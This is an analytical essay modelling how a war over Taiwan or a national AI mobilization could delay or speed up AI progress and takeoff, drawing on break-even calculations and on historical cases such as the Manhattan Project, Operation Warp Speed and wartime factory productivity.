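Governments have more power over permits. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and a government that waived them could save a chip factory years of waiting. But Epoch AI already expects permits to matter less in the current political climate, so part of this gain may be in the baseline. Washington also can't remove the wait for the factory's machines, which come largely from the Dutch company ASML and take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

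### A war that stops progress and then speeds it up

Suppose a war stops all AI progress for four years and mobilization then doubles its speed. The state builds data centres and power plants during the stop, so progress resumes at the doubled speed without further delay. In a run where takeoff was R years away when the war began, it now arrives 4 + R ÷ 2 years after that point.

A run that would have arrived in year 2 now arrives in year 5, and one that would have arrived in year 20 arrives in year 14. A run due in year 8 still arrives then, because the four years it saves make up for the four it lost. The war narrows the forecast by delaying the early runs and bringing the late ones forward, so the gap between the earliest and latest of these runs shrinks from 18 years to nine.

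The break-even point is the amount of remaining progress at which the speed-up exactly repays the stop. Setting the time saved, R × (1 − 1/a), equal to the length of the halt gives

break-even point = halt ÷ (1 − 1/a)

| Speed-up factor | One-year halt | Two-year halt | Four-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
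| 3 | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |

If the speed-up starts only some time after the halt ends, the modeller adds that lag to the break-even point. However large a is, the break-even point is always longer than the halt, so no mobilization can make up for a two-year halt in a run that was two years from the milestone. If a superhuman AI researcher is forecast for 2027, a war that stops progress for a year or more can only delay that milestone.

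A war that begins at a random time brings the milestone forward even less often, because it has to begin while the milestone is still far away. In the example, the ten-year run reaches the milestone sooner only if the war starts in the run's first two years. In the next table, each run has at most one war, which starts at a rate of 5% a year.

| Chance of arrival | No war | War stops progress for 4 years | War stops progress for 4 years, then doubles its speed |
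|---|---|---|---|
| By year 2 | 20% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| By year 5 | 50% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| By year 10 | 70% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| By year 25 | 90% | 82.9% | 89.5% |
| Mean arrival | 11.2 years | 12.6 years | 10.5 years |

Mobilization doesn't change the chance that takeoff arrives by year 5. For arrival by year 25, it restores nearly all the probability that the war removed. The mean arrival time falls below its peacetime value, but only because of the forty-year run. In the other nine runs, takeoff arrives slightly later on average than it would in peacetime.

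That forty-year run gains time from a mobilization that may last nearly two decades, which is a lot to assume. If the speed-up ends after M years and the milestone is still ahead, the time saved is only M × (a − 1). Four years of doubled speed therefore save four years, which only offsets a four-year halt. The run twenty years away then arrives in year 20, instead of year 14 if the speed-up had continued, and no run arrives earlier than it would have without the war. A modeller who includes mobilization should therefore draw both its length and its strength.

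### What happens to takeoff

If the war comes before takeoff and the speed-up lasts until takeoff ends, every takeoff is shorter. At doubled speed, the example's takeoffs of half a year, two years and six years shorten to three months, one year and three years, and the mean falls from 3.15 years to about 1.6. The chance of a fast takeoff, meaning one that lasts less than a year, stays at 30% because the two-year takeoffs now last exactly one year. A slightly larger speed-up would raise the chance to 60%.

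A war that starts during takeoff instead lengthens it. The speed-up would save more time than the stop loses only if more than eight years of progress remained, and no takeoff in the example has that much. A takeoff that would have lasted six years lasts seven, even if the stop comes on its first day.

Even without a war, rivalry could also set off a mobilization at the milestone that starts takeoff, because governments may first take AI seriously then. If the mobilization took two years to have any effect, takeoffs of two years or less would already be over, so the odds of a fast takeoff wouldn't change. Six-year takeoffs would shrink to four years.

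### The atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines

People who expect mobilization to speed up AI most often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project started slowly. According to the Department of Energy's history (2010), a government committee on uranium first met in October 1939, and the first federal money, $6,000, came in February 1940. Roosevelt's government committed fully only after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By spring 1942, about two and a half years after the committee first met, the scientists had a clear goal and plenty of money. So a government can take years to decide to mobilize, before any construction lag begins.

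The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, four years after British scientists estimated that one could be ready in about two. An American committee had been more accurate in May 1941, when it thought a bomb impossible before 1945. The first budget was less accurate than either forecast. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, officials expected to spend about $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946.

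We can't calculate how much the war sped up the Manhattan Project, because nobody knows when the United States would have built a bomb at a peacetime pace. The British report helped by setting out specific plans for a bomb, including how much uranium it would need. The existing supply of ore also helped. There were already 1,200 tons of high-grade ore in storage on Staten Island, more than the 150 tons the project required up to mid-1944.

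Research funding has a worse record when it lacks a clear goal. The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme with American research on energy technology after the 1973 oil embargo. In 2008 dollars, the energy programmes cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project, and most observers consider them less successful. They had to make energy cheap, clean and secure at the same time, and their results had to appeal to private buyers. In all three cases, funding rose quickly and then fell quickly, which is another reason to doubt that a speed-up in AI would last for decades.

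Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, looks like a much larger speed-up. Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. *Maintaining Warp Speed* describes how the programme went from research to deployment in under a year. A forecaster could read this as a tenfold speed-up.

Much of the work on the COVID-19 vaccines came before Operation Warp Speed. Companies such as Moderna and BioNTech had studied messenger RNA vaccines for more than a decade, as *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* notes. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*, Fauci traces the method to a 2005 paper and credits earlier research on HIV and another coronavirus for the design of the protein in the vaccine. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that Moderna took 63 days to go from choosing its vaccine's genetic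 sequence to injecting the first volunteer. That injection was on 16 March 2020, before Warp Speed began in May.

The programme removed waiting from vaccine development. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the programme backed several types of vaccine at once to spread the risk, and that companies let some trial phases overlap with each other and with animal studies. Manufacturers began large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They could afford to because the government had put up more than $18 billion for development and advance purchases, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*.

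AI development has less waiting of this kind to remove. Developers don't need a decade of trials before releasing a model, and they already order chips and build data centres before they know what the next model can do. Competing companies also try different approaches in parallel, as the vaccine makers did. A government that merged the companies into one project could lose that advantage unless it kept separate teams.

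### American research and factories in the Second World War

The Manhattan Project was part of a much wider research effort. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents.

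Gross and Sampat measured the effect by dividing American invention into clusters, each covering one technology in one county. They compared clusters where the office had funded many of the 1940s patents with clusters where it had funded none. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40–50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

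If patents measured progress, that would be a speed-up factor of about 1.4 to 1.5, and the break-even point for a four-year halt would be 12 to 14 years. But the effect took a quarter of a century to grow that large. Some of it came from companies moving into the funded clusters, which may have meant less invention elsewhere. Gross and Sampat find that American patenting in the funded technologies grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, so the gain wasn't only relocation. Still, the study measures long-run growth in patents, so it can't be used to work out how many months sooner radar or anything else arrived because of the contracts.

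War can also slow research through secrecy. Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *Crisis Innovation* that at the height of the war, the government kept secret more than half of new patents in fields such as radar and cryptography, and in some cases 90%. Gross found that this secrecy held back later inventions that would have built on those patents. A secret national AI project could slow the exchange of ideas between researchers in the same way.

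The evidence from factories is mixed. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants. Plants with more orders became more productive, but this alone doesn't show that the orders caused the gains, because the military sent orders to the plants it expected to do well. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in demand unrelated to any one plant. When the military needed more bombers for strategic reasons, all bomber plants got more orders, whether or not they were improving. Measured this way, each extra 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The gains were 60–100% larger in plants already working close to capacity.

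To get around their limits, these plants replaced nearly handmade production with production lines, sent work out to other factories and fought absenteeism. Leading economists thought Roosevelt's target of 50,000 planes over the whole war was impossible, but the industry made about twice that many in 1944 alone.

*The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion for manufacturing as a whole. Productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. It then fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, or by nearly a fifth in total, and was still below its 1941 level in 1948.

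Both findings can be true, because Ilzetzki follows particular aircraft models and Field follows the whole sector as it switched from one product to another. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, gives the example of a factory that stops making B-24 bombers, retools and starts making B-29s. Costs fall steadily during each production run, so the factory seems to be improving. But it starts the second bomber with much higher costs and may finish no more efficient than it began. Shortages reduced efficiency further from 1942, as factories hoarded materials and production stopped and started. The price data are the weakest part of Field's case, because the military was the only buyer of most weapons and nobody knows how much of a new bomber's higher price reflected a better aircraft. For that reason he trusts the comparison of 1941 with 1948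 more than the yearly wartime figures.

Progress can speed up even if productivity falls. If a state triples the resources for AI and each unit achieves a fifth less, total output is still 2.4 times as high. But the disruption from switching tends to come early. Suppose a government moves AI researchers to a secure site and merges their companies, and that progress runs at half speed during the two-year lag before it doubles. A run eight years away then arrives after 5.5 years, which is 2.5 years early. The run 18 months away, which wasn't delayed under the simple rule, arrives nine months late.

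Ilzetzki's result suggests that a mobilization is more likely to speed AI up if it lets companies keep making the same chips and models in larger numbers. But much of that effect may already be in the baseline forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for the output of AI models seemed in May 2026 to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. AI companies, like Ilzetzki's busiest plants, are already short of capacity and presumably looking for ways around their limits.

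The historical cases also differ in how much spare capacity there was, whether people knew what they were trying to make, and whether they could get the materials.

| Case | Spare capacity | Known goal | Intact supply lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Some at the start | Yes, with a plan for reaching it | Yes, for uranium ore |
| Aircraft plants | Little in the busiest plants | Yes | Strained by shortages |
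| American manufacturing as a whole | Until 1942 | Changed with the needs of the war | No, above all for rubber |
| Operation Warp Speed | Limited in vaccine production | Yes, with a method ready to try | Mostly |
| AI mobilization without a war | Little, because chips are scarce | Partly | Yes |
| AI mobilization after the loss of Taiwan's chips | Very little | Partly | No |

AI companies know what to try next but have nothing like the British plan for a bomb, so their goal is only partly known. Ilzetzki and Field disagree about how much spare capacity there was at the start of the Second World War. Ilzetzki describes an economy close to full employment by late 1941, but Field points out that barely 5% of the war's military spending had happened by then and that most rationing was still to come.

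The closest precedent for losing Taiwan's chips is probably the loss of rubber in World War II. By April 1942, Japanese conquests had left the United States with hardly any natural rubber, a vital material that it could barely produce at home. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* finds that the shortage lowered productivity further and hurt the country's military capability, although many people had foreseen the danger.

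### How much a national AI project could add

Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* what the United States could achieve if it pooled private compute and spent on the scale of its largest past projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, and the same share today would be about $122 billion a year. NASA's budget at the peak of the Moon programme would be equivalent to about $244 billion.

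Berg and Ho find that with three years of spending at the higher level, the project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ computations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and the run would come about two years earlier than on the existing trend. It would need the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho don't expect power to be the bottleneck, because the United States already planned to install more gas-fired capacity than that in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

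Under the mobilization rule, the project would complete about four and a half years of growth in training compute in the two and a half years after July 2025, or 1.8 times the normal pace. That speed couldn't last, because much of the gain comes from pooling chips that several companies would have bought anyway. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, equal to about a year of growth. They also warn that developers need time for test runs before such a large jump, and money can't shorten that time much.

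Company spending has since grown enough that $244 billion no longer looks large. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. It also reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold annually. If that continued, Anthropic would pass the Manhattan Project's share of GDP around the middle of 2027 and NASA's by the end of that year. In April, Epoch AI expected the whole industry's capital spending to exceed $1 trillion a year soon. To double that industry spending, a government would have to spend more than 3% of GDP, about eight times the Manhattan Project's peak share, and it would be bidding for chips that factories can't yet make.

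A state can still change who uses the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so merging them into a government project would leave most of it outside. To get the rest, the government would have to take chips from cloud providers and other technology companies, many of which already have paying customers for them. Building the world's largest AI data centre could also give the government only a short lead. The record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so if that pace continues, one twice as large as the record would be only seven months ahead.

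### What governments are doing

The United States has talked about a Manhattan Project for AI more than it has acted on the idea. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made such a programme its top recommendation. A year later President Trump's Genesis Mission order used similar language in directing the national laboratories to use AI for science. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) compares events up to May 2026 with a well-known 2024 forecast that the state would absorb the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national project. Stargate, the largest scheme, was a $500 billion investment plan by private companies and a Gulf investment fund.

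The US government has become a customer of AI companies rather than mobilizing them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, equal to about two days of the company's compute spending in autumn 2026. Contracts that small won't change when takeoff arrives, so a baseline forecast made now includes almost no effect from mobilization. A modeller can add that effect with little risk of counting it twice.

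China has stronger powers to direct its companies than the United States does but, by Parrack's estimate, only about a ninth of the compute. Even a project that pooled every AI chip in China would have less compute than the leading American company if that company held more than a ninth of the American total. A Chinese mobilization would bring the frontier forward only if China overtook the American leader. Its larger effect might be on the US government, which could respond by mobilizing too or by dropping plans to slow down.

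### Would a war over Taiwan shorten the wait?

In the play-money prediction market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, traders gave an 18% chance that military research would speed AI up more than the loss of chips would slow it down. One commenter argued that the war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the disruption to chips. Another expected the war to devastate chip factories.

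This is weak evidence. The market is small and pays out only if there is a war. Its outcome would also depend on what forecasters say after the war starts about the date of artificial general intelligence, since nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the war. The 18% also isn't the chance that a war leads to mobilization, because a government could mobilize on a huge scale and still fail to make up for the missing chips.

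*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also concludes that a war would almost certainly slow AI down, because it would disrupt access to compute. The United States would keep TSMC's Arizona factory and whatever Intel could produce. China's own factories might survive the war largely unharmed, but they are not very competitive. So a war might slow both countries while leaving the American lead over China intact.

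Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan would give the government more reason to push for a national project like theirs, but would make it harder for Nvidia to supply it. Suppose the project somehow achieved its full two-year gain and this brought AI forward by two years. If losing Taiwan's chips delayed AI by four years, AI would still arrive at least two years late in every run. To do better, mobilization would have to keep progress faster for many years. New chip factories could make this possible, but they take the longest to build.

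The case for a shorter wait is therefore strongest when takeoff is decades away and chip production recovers early. It also requires the military to spend its money on the most advanced AI. One commenter on the prediction market thought the expectation of an invasion was already driving innovation in drone warfare, but better drones don't necessarily bring the automation of AI research closer.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that if American or Chinese leaders came to see AI's importance during a war over Taiwan, they might start secret national AI projects and attack each other's chip factories and data centres. Enough sabotage could cause a long delay. A modeller who assumes that some wars speed AI up should therefore give those same wars a higher chance of destroying the compute that the speed-up needs.
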